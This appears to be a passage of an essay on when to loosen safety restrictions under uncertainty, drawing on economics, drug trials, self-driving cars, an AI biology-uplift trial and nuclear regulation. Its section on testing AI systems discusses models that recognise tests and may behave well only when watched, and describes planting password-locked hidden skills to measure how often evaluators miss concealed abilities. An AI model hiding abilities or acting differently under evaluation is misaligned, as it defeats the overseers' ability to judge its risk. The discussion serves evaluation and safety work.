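Publishing an AI model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, goes far beyond that. Anyone can copy the files and run the model on their own machines, and the developer can't recall the copies. A company might call the first month after publication a trial and monitor it closely, but if the model turns out to be dangerous, the people who want to misuse it will already have it. The trial therefore exposes everyone to the full harm. In the example, the trial's value is −2.00 no matter how good the monitoring is.

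The developer could first offer the model through its own servers as a trial, but a clean record there would be only indirect evidence that publishing the weights is safe. The developer can filter requests and ban users on its own servers, while people who download the weights can remove many of the safeguards.

Economists have studied a similar problem in land use. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) independently showed that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits is biased toward irreversible decisions. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace an uncertain future value with its average before deciding will build too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

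OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains this with a forest that someone wants to turn into farmland. The forest's value is uncertain but will become clear later. If it turns out to be high, for instance because the forest contains useful genetic material, keeping the forest is worth 320 in total. If it is low, keeping the forest is worth 60. Waiting and then clearing the forest is worth 140 in either case.

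Suppose the forest's value is equally likely to turn out high or low. Deciding now to keep it forever is worth 190 on average, and clearing it today is worth 210. Waiting is worth 230 on average, because the owner can then keep the forest if its value is high and clear it if its value is low. Waiting is therefore worth more than either decision made now, but an owner who makes the usual comparison, between 210 and 190, would mistakenly clear the forest today.

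The name for the extra value is *option value*, or *quasi-option value*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short proof that it is never negative. Let *X* be the future value of keeping the land as it is and *Y* the future value of developing it. Someone who can wait for the facts expects to get the average of whichever is larger, and someone who has to decide beforehand gets whichever has the larger average:

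*E*[max(*X*, *Y*)] ≥ max(*E*[*X*], *E*[*Y*])

The left side can't be smaller, since a person who learns the facts can always ignore them. It is larger if the facts might change the decision.

Option value raises the threshold for an irreversible relaxation. Return to the model weights, with *B* = 1 and *H* = 99, and suppose that a year of research would settle whether publication is safe, at the cost of one-tenth of the benefit. At *p* = 0.995 the ordinary formula says to publish, and publishing now is worth 0.50. Waiting is worth about 0.90. If *c* is the share of the benefit lost by waiting, publishing now is better only when

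*p* > *H* / (*H* + *cB*)

Here the threshold is about 0.999 instead of 0.99. The formula assumes that the research gives a conclusive answer, so less conclusive research would raise the threshold less.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes the 1974 paper as saying that an irreversible act may still be worth doing after its benefits have been reduced to allow for irreversibility. The OECD adds that there is nothing to gain from delay if nobody will learn anything by waiting. Asking for more time is therefore a good argument only from someone who can say what they expect to find out and how.

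It also matters whether people can learn without acting. Fisher and Hanemann call this *independent learning*. For example, biologists can study the medicinal uses of plants without cutting down the forest. In *dependent learning*, only acting produces the information. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. Dependent learning strengthens the case for a small trial. Fisher and Hanemann thought learning was often independent in environmental decisions, because the doubt was usually about the damage, which scientists could study separately. A developer can likewise learn a lot about a model's dangerous abilities in a laboratory, but much less about how thousands of strangers will try to use it.

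Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where both the money spent on controls and the damage done while governments wait for better science are unrecoverable. The death of a patient while a restriction delays research is also a permanent loss. These losses count against waiting, and if they are large enough, they outweigh its option value.

Option value varies a lot in practice. A study of Costa Rican forests found that it mattered less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Economists also disagree about how widely the 1974 result holds when the choice is a matter of degree. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that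 it holds more widely than most people think, but finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) accepts a precautionary principle on these grounds, though he criticizes the strong version. He thinks it often makes sense to pay a premium to keep options open while new information comes in. Calling it a premium helps because we can then ask whether it is too high.

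### When nobody can estimate the numbers

All this assumes that someone can roughly estimate *p* and *H*. For a new AI capability, experts' estimates of *p* may range from 0.5 to 0.999, and the harm may never have happened before. Several rules can guide the decision without reliable estimates.

**Maximin** is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. In the example, the worst outcome is 0 if the restriction is kept and −99 if it is relaxed, so the restriction stays. The philosopher John Rawls thought this caution was reasonable in special cases where the probabilities are unreliable, the chooser cares little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could end in something intolerable. A filter that might prevent an engineered pandemic, and mostly blocks questions asked out of idle curiosity, would come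 close to meeting these conditions.

Outside those conditions, following maximin leads to strange choices. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York choosing between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Under maximin, he should take the bad job, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Evidence that raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.9999 also makes no difference to the choice as long as the disaster remains possible. And if keeping the restriction could also end in disaster, the decision depends on who can imagine the worse outcome.

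**Minimax regret**, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the loss from not having chosen the better option. Keeping the restriction has a regret of 1 if the relaxation is safe, and relaxing it has a regret of 99 if the relaxation is dangerous, so again the restriction stays. The rule's attraction is that it counts the missed benefit, which maximin ignores when the benefit isn't part of the worst case. With only these two options, though, it recommends relaxing whenever *B* is greater than *H*. The threshold formula recommends the same at *p* = 0.5, so minimax regret in effect treats safety and danger as equally likely in every case.

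Minimax regret is also easy to manipulate. Suppose a council compares its ten-tonne limit with a twelve-tonne limit that would gain 4 if the bridge is sound and lose 5 if it isn't. The largest possible regret is 4 for ten tonnes and 5 for twelve, so the council stays at ten. Then a haulier proposes twenty tonnes, which would gain 12 or lose 20. The largest possible regret is now 12 for ten tonnes, 8 for twelve and 20 for twenty. The council switches to twelve, although it has learned nothing about the bridge and nobody on the council wants twenty.

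**Ranges of probability** require less precision than a single estimate but still use the evidence. If the experts agree only that *p* is between 0.95 and 0.995, the decision is easy when the threshold is 0.90 or 0.999, because the whole range is on one side of it. When the threshold is 0.99, the range has values on both sides, and the institution needs another rule. It could act on the lowest value, which is cautious but rewards anyone who can lower the bottom of the range. A better first step is to look for an option that does well across the whole range. The trial with 90% detection is worth about +0.41 if *p* is 0.95 and +0.94 if *p* is 0.995, so the institution can run it without resolving the disagreement about *p*.

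When *H* is catastrophic, the threshold can be too high to meet. If the harm is a million times the benefit, *p* has to exceed 0.999999. Nobody can show that, because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the analysis is greater than one in a million. Under the formula, the restriction then stays for as long as the disaster is conceivable. Changing the proposal is usually more productive than trying to estimate *p* more precisely. If a developer can loosen the part of a biology filter that covers digestion and leave the part that covers viruses alone, this removes most of the catastrophic harm from *H*, and the developer can judge the remaining harm in the ordinary way.

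### How much evidence is behind the probability

John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that evidence has both a *balance* and a *weight*. The balance between the evidence for and against a claim determines its probability, while the weight is roughly how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. An engineer could conclude that a bridge is 97% likely to be safe after one afternoon's inspection or after five years of measurements, but the evidence would have more weight in the second case.

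Keynes wrote in a later book, examined in *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990), that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable". In *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, Peden (2018) defends measuring weight by the width of the range of probabilities. The five years of measurements might support a range of 0.96 to 0.98, and the afternoon's inspection a range of 0.80 to 0.99.

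The clearest case for requiring weight as well as probability is an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organizer sues one spectator, with no evidence except these numbers. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, which is enough under the civil standard, yet almost everyone thinks it would be unjust to make him pay. One explanation is that there is too little evidence.

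The argument against relying on the weight of evidence is that weight alone doesn't determine what to do. Someone can always ask for another study, and an institution that refuses to decide until there is enough evidence is in effect deciding to keep the restriction. Keynes himself was unsure how important the concept of weight was.

The weight of the evidence is most useful for deciding whether to wait or run a trial. If five years of measurements have settled at 97%, another month will hardly change the figure, and the institution may as well apply the threshold now. If the 97% comes from one afternoon, a few more inspections could move it above 99% or below 90%, so there is much more to gain from gathering more evidence before acting irreversibly.

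Evidence can also be incomplete because one side is withholding some of it. The legal scholar Dale Nance argues that a court should have all the evidence one would expect from a conscientious investigation, and that a judge can rule against a party that fails to produce it. The same rule would suit an AI developer that wants to loosen a filter. If the developer has a year of logs on what the filter blocked but offers only a summary, a probability calculated from that summary should not count in its favor.

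## What weak evidence can and cannot show

People who want a restriction loosened tend to argue that nothing has gone wrong so far, that researchers looked for harm and found none, or that several small signs all suggest loosening is safe. Before comparing any of this evidence with its threshold, an institution should ask how likely it would be to see the same evidence if loosening the restriction were dangerous. If that is quite likely, the evidence should hardly change anyone's mind, however reassuring it sounds.

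### A clean record

A drug trial with 300 patients would probably show no cases of a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000. The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives the most that a clean record can rule out. Let *r* be the chance that any one patient has the side effect. If the patients are independent of each other, the chance that all *n* of them escape it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% convention, the highest rate that the record leaves open is the one at which so clean a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

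(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is very close to −*r*, so

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the upper 95% confidence limit on the side effect's true rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 300 patients and no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. With 3,000, the limit falls to 0.1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients without a case. A single case raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

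The limit is not an estimate of the rate, which could be zero. It also doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/*n*, because that probability depends on what people had reason to believe before the trials. The formula holds only if the trials are independent and conditions stay the same. A developer learns much less about a filter from 300 questions by one user than from one question each by 300 users.

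### Self-driving cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were safe. American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

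It takes even longer to show that the cars are slightly better than people. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles of driving. In 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

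Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven enough miles to settle part of the question. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the latest peer-reviewed study that Waymo cites, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the main results were 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

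Waymo publishes its own newer figures, using similar methods. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had roughly 180 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the more than 1,000 that average human drivers would have had in the same areas. They had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had.

Such numbers require far fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's billions because injuries are much more common than deaths and the difference is large. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) made both points when the company had only 6.1 million miles of supervised driving to analyze.

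The comparison with human drivers is imperfect, but for injuries on the streets where Waymo operates, the evidence is no longer weak. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward by an estimate. Waymo concedes that it can't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. But these problems would have to be enormous to create an 82% difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report.

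For deaths it still is. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if no Waymo car had been in a fatal crash, the company would be just short of showing that its cars are no worse than average. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. (The national rate also includes freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison, so the right figure for city streets may be different.)

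The fall in serious injuries is good indirect evidence about deaths, since crashes that seriously injure people have much in common with those that kill them. It would mislead only if the software had a rare fault that killed people without first causing a number of lesser injuries. Nobody has shown such a fault, but three deaths' worth of driving is too little to exclude one.

A short record with no serious crashes can be weak evidence of safety. Waymo (2026) reported no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 on average over the same distance. But with that average, human drivers would also have none about 30% of the time. Waymo's evidence about less serious crashes in Atlanta is much stronger, and the company was right to claim statistical significance only for those.

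Waymo pools miles from many versions of its software, and the safety record of older versions doesn't automatically carry over to the next one. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher cites Phil Koopman's point that the assumption of unchanged conditions is normally wrong. The researcher still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because a safety claim that fails when every mile counts will also fail when some miles don't. He also thinks it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to engineers' earlier confidence, since they always know something else about a car before they put it on the road.

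### A record made under the restriction

The council's bridge has gone ten years without a crack under a ten-tonne limit. It may always have been able to carry more, or the limit may have prevented cracks. Another ten years without a crack under the same limit would fit both explanations equally well.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) explains that when two incompatible explanations predict the same observations, more observations of the same kind can't show which one is true. One of its examples is a count of disease cases, which may be low because few people are ill or because few of the ill get tested. Telling the difference requires another kind of evidence.

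For a restriction, the missing evidence is what happens without it. If the restriction is preventing harm, there should be more harm where it is absent. If the danger was never there, its absence should make no difference. There are several ways to look:

- **Similar places without the restriction.** A neighboring council may have a bridge of the same design and no limit. The comparison is only as good as the similarity between the bridges and the traffic.
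- **The time before the restriction.** If cracks were appearing every year and stopped when the limit came in, the limit probably deserves some credit, unless the council also repaired the bridge that year.
- **Cases that the restriction stopped.** The council can weigh the lorries it turns back and calculate what they would have done to the beams.
- **A random exception.** An institution can lift the restriction for some cases chosen by lot and compare them with the rest. This gives the clearest answer, because chance alone decides which cases are in which group, but it is acceptable only where a mistake would do limited harm.

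An AI developer is well placed to use the third method because it can keep the requests its filter blocks. Suppose a filter blocks 100,000 requests a month. Experts read a random sample of 1,000 and find none that would have helped anyone do harm if answered. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all blocked requests could still be dangerous, which is 300 a month. That may be tolerable if those requests could lead only to insults, but it clearly isn't if they could lead to biological weapons.

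The logs also leave out people who never asked. Someone who knows about the filter may not bother making a dangerous request, so the blocked requests will look more innocent than those that would arrive if the filter were relaxed. A developer can partly correct for this by having a team try to misuse the unfiltered model in a secure setting.

Waymo's record is persuasive because it includes this kind of comparison, with human drivers on the same streets. But the company's taxis also operate under limits, and the published comparison covers only surface streets in places with little or no snow. Those 271 million miles are therefore strong evidence for allowing more taxis on similar streets, but weak evidence for allowing them onto icy freeways. The engineers' comparison on the night before the Challenger launch had the same gap, because it left out the flights with undamaged O-rings.

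### A study that found no difference

An experiment usually gives better evidence than a record, because the experimenters choose what to compare. But an experiment that finds nothing is easy to misread, as with a recent trial of AI and laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI chatbots help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants the laboratory methods, and they had to work out from an inventory which materials they needed, including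 those for a harmless virus that biologists often use to carry genes.

The study mainly measured how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial's main result doesn't show that AI gives novices no help, or *uplift*, as people in the field call it, though someone who wanted to remove a biology filter could truthfully quote it as "a randomized trial found that AI gives novices no significant help". The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI reducing a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

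The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

We can turn this into a measure of how much the finding is worth. If AI made no difference, a trial like this would find nothing significant about 95% of the time. If AI doubled the odds of success, it would still find nothing about 64% of the time. The words "no significant difference" therefore favor no uplift over doubled odds by only 95 to 64, or about 1.5 to 1. (The exact counts contain a little more information. By a rough calculation, they favor no uplift by about 2.4 to 1.)

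Other results from the same trial, however, suggest that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%.

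The researchers decided on the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to treat it with some caution. Still, it uses much more of the data than the main result does. The AI of mid-2025 probably helped beginners a little and probably didn't make them several times as successful, which is quite different from "no uplift".

### Testing for a tolerable difference

Hong and colleagues designed a *superiority trial*, in which researchers assume that AI makes no difference and look for evidence that it does. Somebody who wants to loosen a restriction needs to start from the opposite assumption, as in the equivalence tests that Adelman proposed for pesticides. An equivalence test checks whether a difference is small in both directions. For a safety decision, usually only one direction matters, so the right tool is a *non-inferiority test*, which checks whether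 the new arrangement is worse than the old one by more than a stated margin.

For a biology filter, the test might go like this:

1. Before the trial, the institution decides how much uplift would be too much. Say it chooses a doubling of the success rate.
2. The researchers start by assuming that AI at least doubles it.
3. They reject this assumption only if the whole 95% interval is below 2.

Hong and colleagues' results would fail this test, because both intervals above extend to 2.62. The same results would pass with a margin of 3 but fail with a margin of 2.5, so the institution has to choose the margin before it sees the results, as it does with the ratio of harm to benefit.

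Researchers should set the margin according to the harm, not according to what is practical to measure. If a doubling of the number of capable amateurs would be a catastrophe, a trial that can only rule out a tripling isn't good enough. Ruling out a smaller increase takes more participants. Suppose that 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in this trial, and that AI makes no difference. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, with a 5% risk of wrongly doing so, researchers would need about 360 people in each group, nearly five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. They would need fewer if they chose a task that more people can finish, but an easier task is less like the one that people worry about.

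Even a perfect trial in the summer of 2025 could have measured only the models available then. Participants worked mostly with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Anthropic released Fable 5 ten months after it ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

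The participants may also have got less out of the models than other people would. They had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups found YouTube the most helpful resource. People with more practice, or with software that guides them through each step, might do better with the same models.

Some old results about AI therefore stay informative longer than others. If a trial had found that the models of 2025 gave dangerous help, it would be reasonable to assume that later ones can too, since abilities have tended to grow. A finding that the older models gave little help is much weaker evidence about their successors. An institution that relies on such a finding to loosen a restriction should repeat the trial with the model it wants to release, or at least show that the new model is no better at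 the relevant tasks.

### Adding up weak signals

Several pieces of weak evidence can be strong together. The usual way to combine them is with *likelihood ratios*. A piece of evidence's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it if the relaxation is safe, divided by the probability of seeing it if the relaxation is dangerous. The null result above had a ratio of about 1.5 for "no uplift" against "doubled odds". Evidence with a ratio of 1 is worthless because it is equally likely either way.

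To use the ratios, we write the starting probability as odds and multiply:

odds after = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

Suppose a developer thinks a relaxation is 70% likely to be safe, so the odds are 7 to 3, or about 2.33. It asks three teams to search its logs for signs of danger. If the relaxation is safe, each team will report that it found nothing. If the relaxation is dangerous, each team still has a 44% chance of finding nothing. A clean report has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.44, or about 2.27, and three clean reports seem to have a ratio of 2.27³, or about 11.7. The odds rise to about 27 to 1, which is a probability of 96%. If the threshold is 95%, the developer can go ahead.

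But the multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent once we know whether the relaxation is safe, and these aren't, because all three teams read the same logs. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the logs never recorded the danger, in which case every team will miss it. If the logs did record it, each team independently has a 20% chance of overlooking it. The chance that one team misses the danger is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44, as before. The chance that all three miss it is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20³, or about 0.306, so the ratio is only about 3.3.

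| Clean reports | Probability of safety if the reports were independent | Probability of safety with shared logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 92% | 88% |
| 3 | 96% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 89% |

If every team reviews the same logs, the probability can't rise above 89%, however many teams there are, because none of them can find evidence the logs don't contain. Three reviews bring it to 88%. If another team then ran its own experiment, with the same 44% chance of missing the danger but for unrelated reasons, the probability would rise to almost 95%, more than any number of further log reviews could achieve.

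Mukundan and colleagues similarly point out that measurements may agree because they share a bias. So before counting the studies in favor of a relaxation, it helps to list what each one relied on. The self-driving evidence is a fairly good case. IIHS is independent of Waymo and decided for itself which crashes were serious enough to count. However, it took its crash data from the same federal reports that Waymo uses, and its mileage figures from Waymo, which provides them voluntarily. If the mileage figures were wrong, both analyses would be wrong in the same direction.

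Other evidence avoids part of this problem. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which needs no mileage data, but it still uses the federal reports and can't show how often the cars crash. It also describes a study that used a different record, insurance claims, and likewise found large reductions. Four studies whose weaknesses partly overlap provide weaker evidence than four independent studies, but considerably stronger evidence than one.

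### Tests of AI systems

All these difficulties get worse when the evidence comes from testing an AI model. Engineers who assess an aircraft begin with a specification of what each part should do. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that AI developers have no such specification to start from, because they discover what a model can do only after training it.

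A test that finds no dangerous ability may mean only that the testers didn't know how to bring it out. A model that fails a task when asked once may succeed with a better prompt, software tools or a hundred attempts. Lee and colleagues note that some behavior appears only in conditions close to real use. A determined user with months to spare may also try things that a test team with two weeks did not.

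Models may recognize that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report in their 2026 review that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes said during tests that it thought it was being tested. This doesn't prove that such models behave worse at other times. But we would expect good behavior in a recognized test both from a safe model and from one that behaves well only when it detects a test, so more results of the same kind can't show which kind of model is being tested.

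The third difficulty is that developers largely assess their own models, and even an honest company may stop looking once it gets an answer it likes. Developers also often argue that a new model is no riskier than what people already use, and Lee and colleagues observe that nobody formally certified many of those systems either. A company that builds its product on another firm's model may also find that an update has changed the model since the assessment.

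These defects all make a dangerous model more likely to get a reassuring result, which lowers the likelihood ratio. Suppose every safe model passes a test, and only 10% of dangerous models pass when the testers bring out their full abilities. With full abilities brought out, a pass has a ratio of 10. If there is a 40% chance that the testers fail to bring out the dangerous ability, a dangerous model passes 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 46% of the time, and the ratio drops to about 2.2. Repeating the test with the same methods will hardly help because it will tend to miss the same ability, just as ten teams couldn't find what was missing from the logs.

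A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. If a model gives working instructions for something dangerous, it can do so, even if the test has weaknesses. Tests of AI are therefore better at justifying a restriction than at justifying its removal. A defender of the restriction could take this too far and dismiss every favorable result because the model might be hiding something. No evidence could answer that objection as stated, so the defender needs to estimate how often these tests miss an ability the model has.

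A developer can roughly estimate how often its testers would miss a hidden skill by planting one in a copy of the model. It trains the copy to have a known, harmless skill and to conceal it unless the user types a password, then gives the copy to testers who don't know the password. If they find the skill in only half of such trials, their failure to find a hidden skill in the real model is weak evidence that it has none. If they find it nearly every time, that failure is stronger evidence, though a planted skill may be easier to find than one that arose by itself in training. Outside testers can run the same exercise, which also reduces the problem of developers evaluating their own work.

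Some relaxations depend much less on such tests. If a filter blocks questions whose answers are in every school biology textbook, the developer can judge what an accurate answer would add without knowing the limits of the model's abilities. It can have biologists check the answers against the textbook. It still has to confirm that the narrower filter allows only those additional questions, but it can test the filter directly with thousands of examples that should be allowed or blocked.

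## Limited and reversible changes

An institution can partially relax a restriction by narrowing its scope, as when a developer unblocks textbook questions but keeps the rest of its biology filter. It can also exempt vetted users, add a compensating safeguard, run a time-limited trial, or relax the restriction in stages. The institution learns different things from each option about whether to go further.

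### Five ways to loosen part of a restriction

The council could **narrow the scope** of its ten-tonne limit by exempting buses, since it knows what they weigh and when they cross. This would teach it a lot about how buses affect the bridge, but very little about gravel lorries. Narrowing works when something easy to check separates the harmless cases from the dangerous ones. It fails when people can qualify for the exemption by describing their case differently, for instance by presenting a virology question as homework.

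The council could instead **exempt vetted users**, such as hauliers who own a scale and have never overloaded a lorry. Their crossings would show how the beams carry fifteen tonnes, but not what careless drivers would do without a limit, because the exemption excludes them. Vetted access to AI models likewise doesn't show what unvetted users would do. Vetting also fails if it checks people's credentials but not what they do with their access, or if someone else can borrow or steal that access.

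A **compensating safeguard** replaces some of the protection that a restriction gave. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, is an example. In 1975 doctors in Finland discovered that it could leave patients with almost no white blood cells, and eight people died. The FDA approved it in 1989 for patients whom other drugs had not helped, on condition that they had a weekly blood test. Pharmacists could not dispense the next week's tablets without the result. Gilbert Honigfeld and colleagues reported in 1998 on the 99,502 Americans who took clozapine in the first five years. The blood disorder affected 382 of them and killed 12. At the rates doctors had seen before approval, about 149 would have died.

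The blood tests also recorded how often and when the disorder occurred, which the FDA could use when it later allowed less frequent testing. The FDA dropped the compulsory program in 2025. A safeguard like this fails if people get tired of operating it, or if one fault can disable both the safeguard and the remaining protection.

As the earlier calculation showed, a **time-limited trial** is worth running only if it would probably reveal the danger in time to stop most of the harm. The council also has to be able to end the trial. If hauliers buy heavier lorries during a six-month trial, the council will find it hard to restore the ten-tonne limit in the seventh month. It can make this easier by announcing at the start that the old limit will return on a fixed date unless the council votes otherwise.

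**Staged relaxation** repeats the trial at increasing size, perhaps at eleven tonnes, then twelve, then thirteen. Each stage gives useful evidence about the next if the danger grows gradually, as when a beam bends a little further with each tonne. But if a bolt holds perfectly at thirteen tonnes and snaps at fourteen, the three successful stages would have given the engineers no warning and made everyone more confident.

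### How American nuclear plants change their safety rules

Each American nuclear plant has a *licensing basis*, the set of rules, technical limits and commitments that its operator must follow. Operators often want to loosen part of it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced a guide for such requests in 1998, according to its *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998). *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) is the NRC's revision of this guide, known as Regulatory Guide 1.174. Operators may use other methods, but they must justify the analysis.

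The guide has five principles:

1. The change complies with current regulations, unless the operator is openly asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with *defense in depth*, the use of several layers of protection so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them.
3. It leaves sufficient safety margins, which here means enough spare capacity to allow for errors in the analysis and data.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
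5. The operator monitors the effects of the change.

The operator should also consider the original reasons for each requirement it wants to change. If a change would increase risk, the operator has to describe the benefits, which should be in proportion to the increase.

The fourth principle has numerical limits, which operators check with a *probabilistic risk assessment*. This model lists the combinations of failures that could cause an accident, estimates how often each would happen, and adds up the frequencies. One result is the *core damage frequency*, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that severely damage the fuel. Another is the *large early release frequency*, the same measure for accidents that would release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby could get to safety.

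| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Increase in large early release frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers it, normally without a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if the plant's totals are below 10⁻⁴ for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for large early release |
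| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Would not normally consider it |

An increase of 10⁻⁶ means one extra accident in a million years of operation. The NRC describes the boundaries as intentionally blurry and examines a request more closely as the numbers approach them.

The guide mentions a possible system in which operators could drop every measure that isn't needed for adequate protection, the legal minimum. The NRC rejected this because the risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry.

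### One change worked through the guide

Suppose a nuclear plant has two emergency diesel generators that run its cooling pumps if the grid fails. The operator is allowed to have one out of service for three days a year and wants to raise the limit to fourteen, so that it can do major repairs without shutting down the reactor. The figures here are invented.

The operator first looks up why the limit is three days. While one diesel is disassembled, a grid failure and a fault in the other diesel could leave the pumps without power, so the rule keeps that period short. No regulation forbids a longer period, which satisfies the first principle.

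Next comes the risk. The plant's core damage frequency is 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year. While one diesel is out of service, the rate is higher by 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Eleven more days of this each year add

(11 / 365) × 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁶

This increase is in the middle row of the table. The new total, about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, is below 10⁻⁴, so the NRC would consider the request. If one core damage accident in twenty leads to a large early release, the second measure rises by about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. That increase is also in the middle row, and the total is below the ceiling for that measure.

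The weak point is defense in depth, because for eleven more days a year the plant has one backup instead of two. The operator therefore offers to bring in a portable generator during the repairs. If the generator removes three-quarters of the added risk, the increase in core damage frequency drops to 0.9 × 10⁻⁶, just inside the top row. The NRC prefers permanent equipment, so the operator has to show that it isn't relying too heavily on temporary measures.

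The operator also has to test its assumptions. If the remaining diesel fails twice as often as the model assumes, the increase roughly doubles to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ and is back in the middle row. The change is still acceptable because the plant's total risk is low, but the operator shouldn't describe it as very small. After approval, it keeps count of how often the diesels fail and investigates the causes. (A real request would also have to follow a companion guide on repair times, the NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021).)

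If the NRC is less sure of the analysis, it expects the operator to introduce the change more slowly or in fewer places. Inconclusive evidence can therefore lead to a smaller change instead of a refusal.

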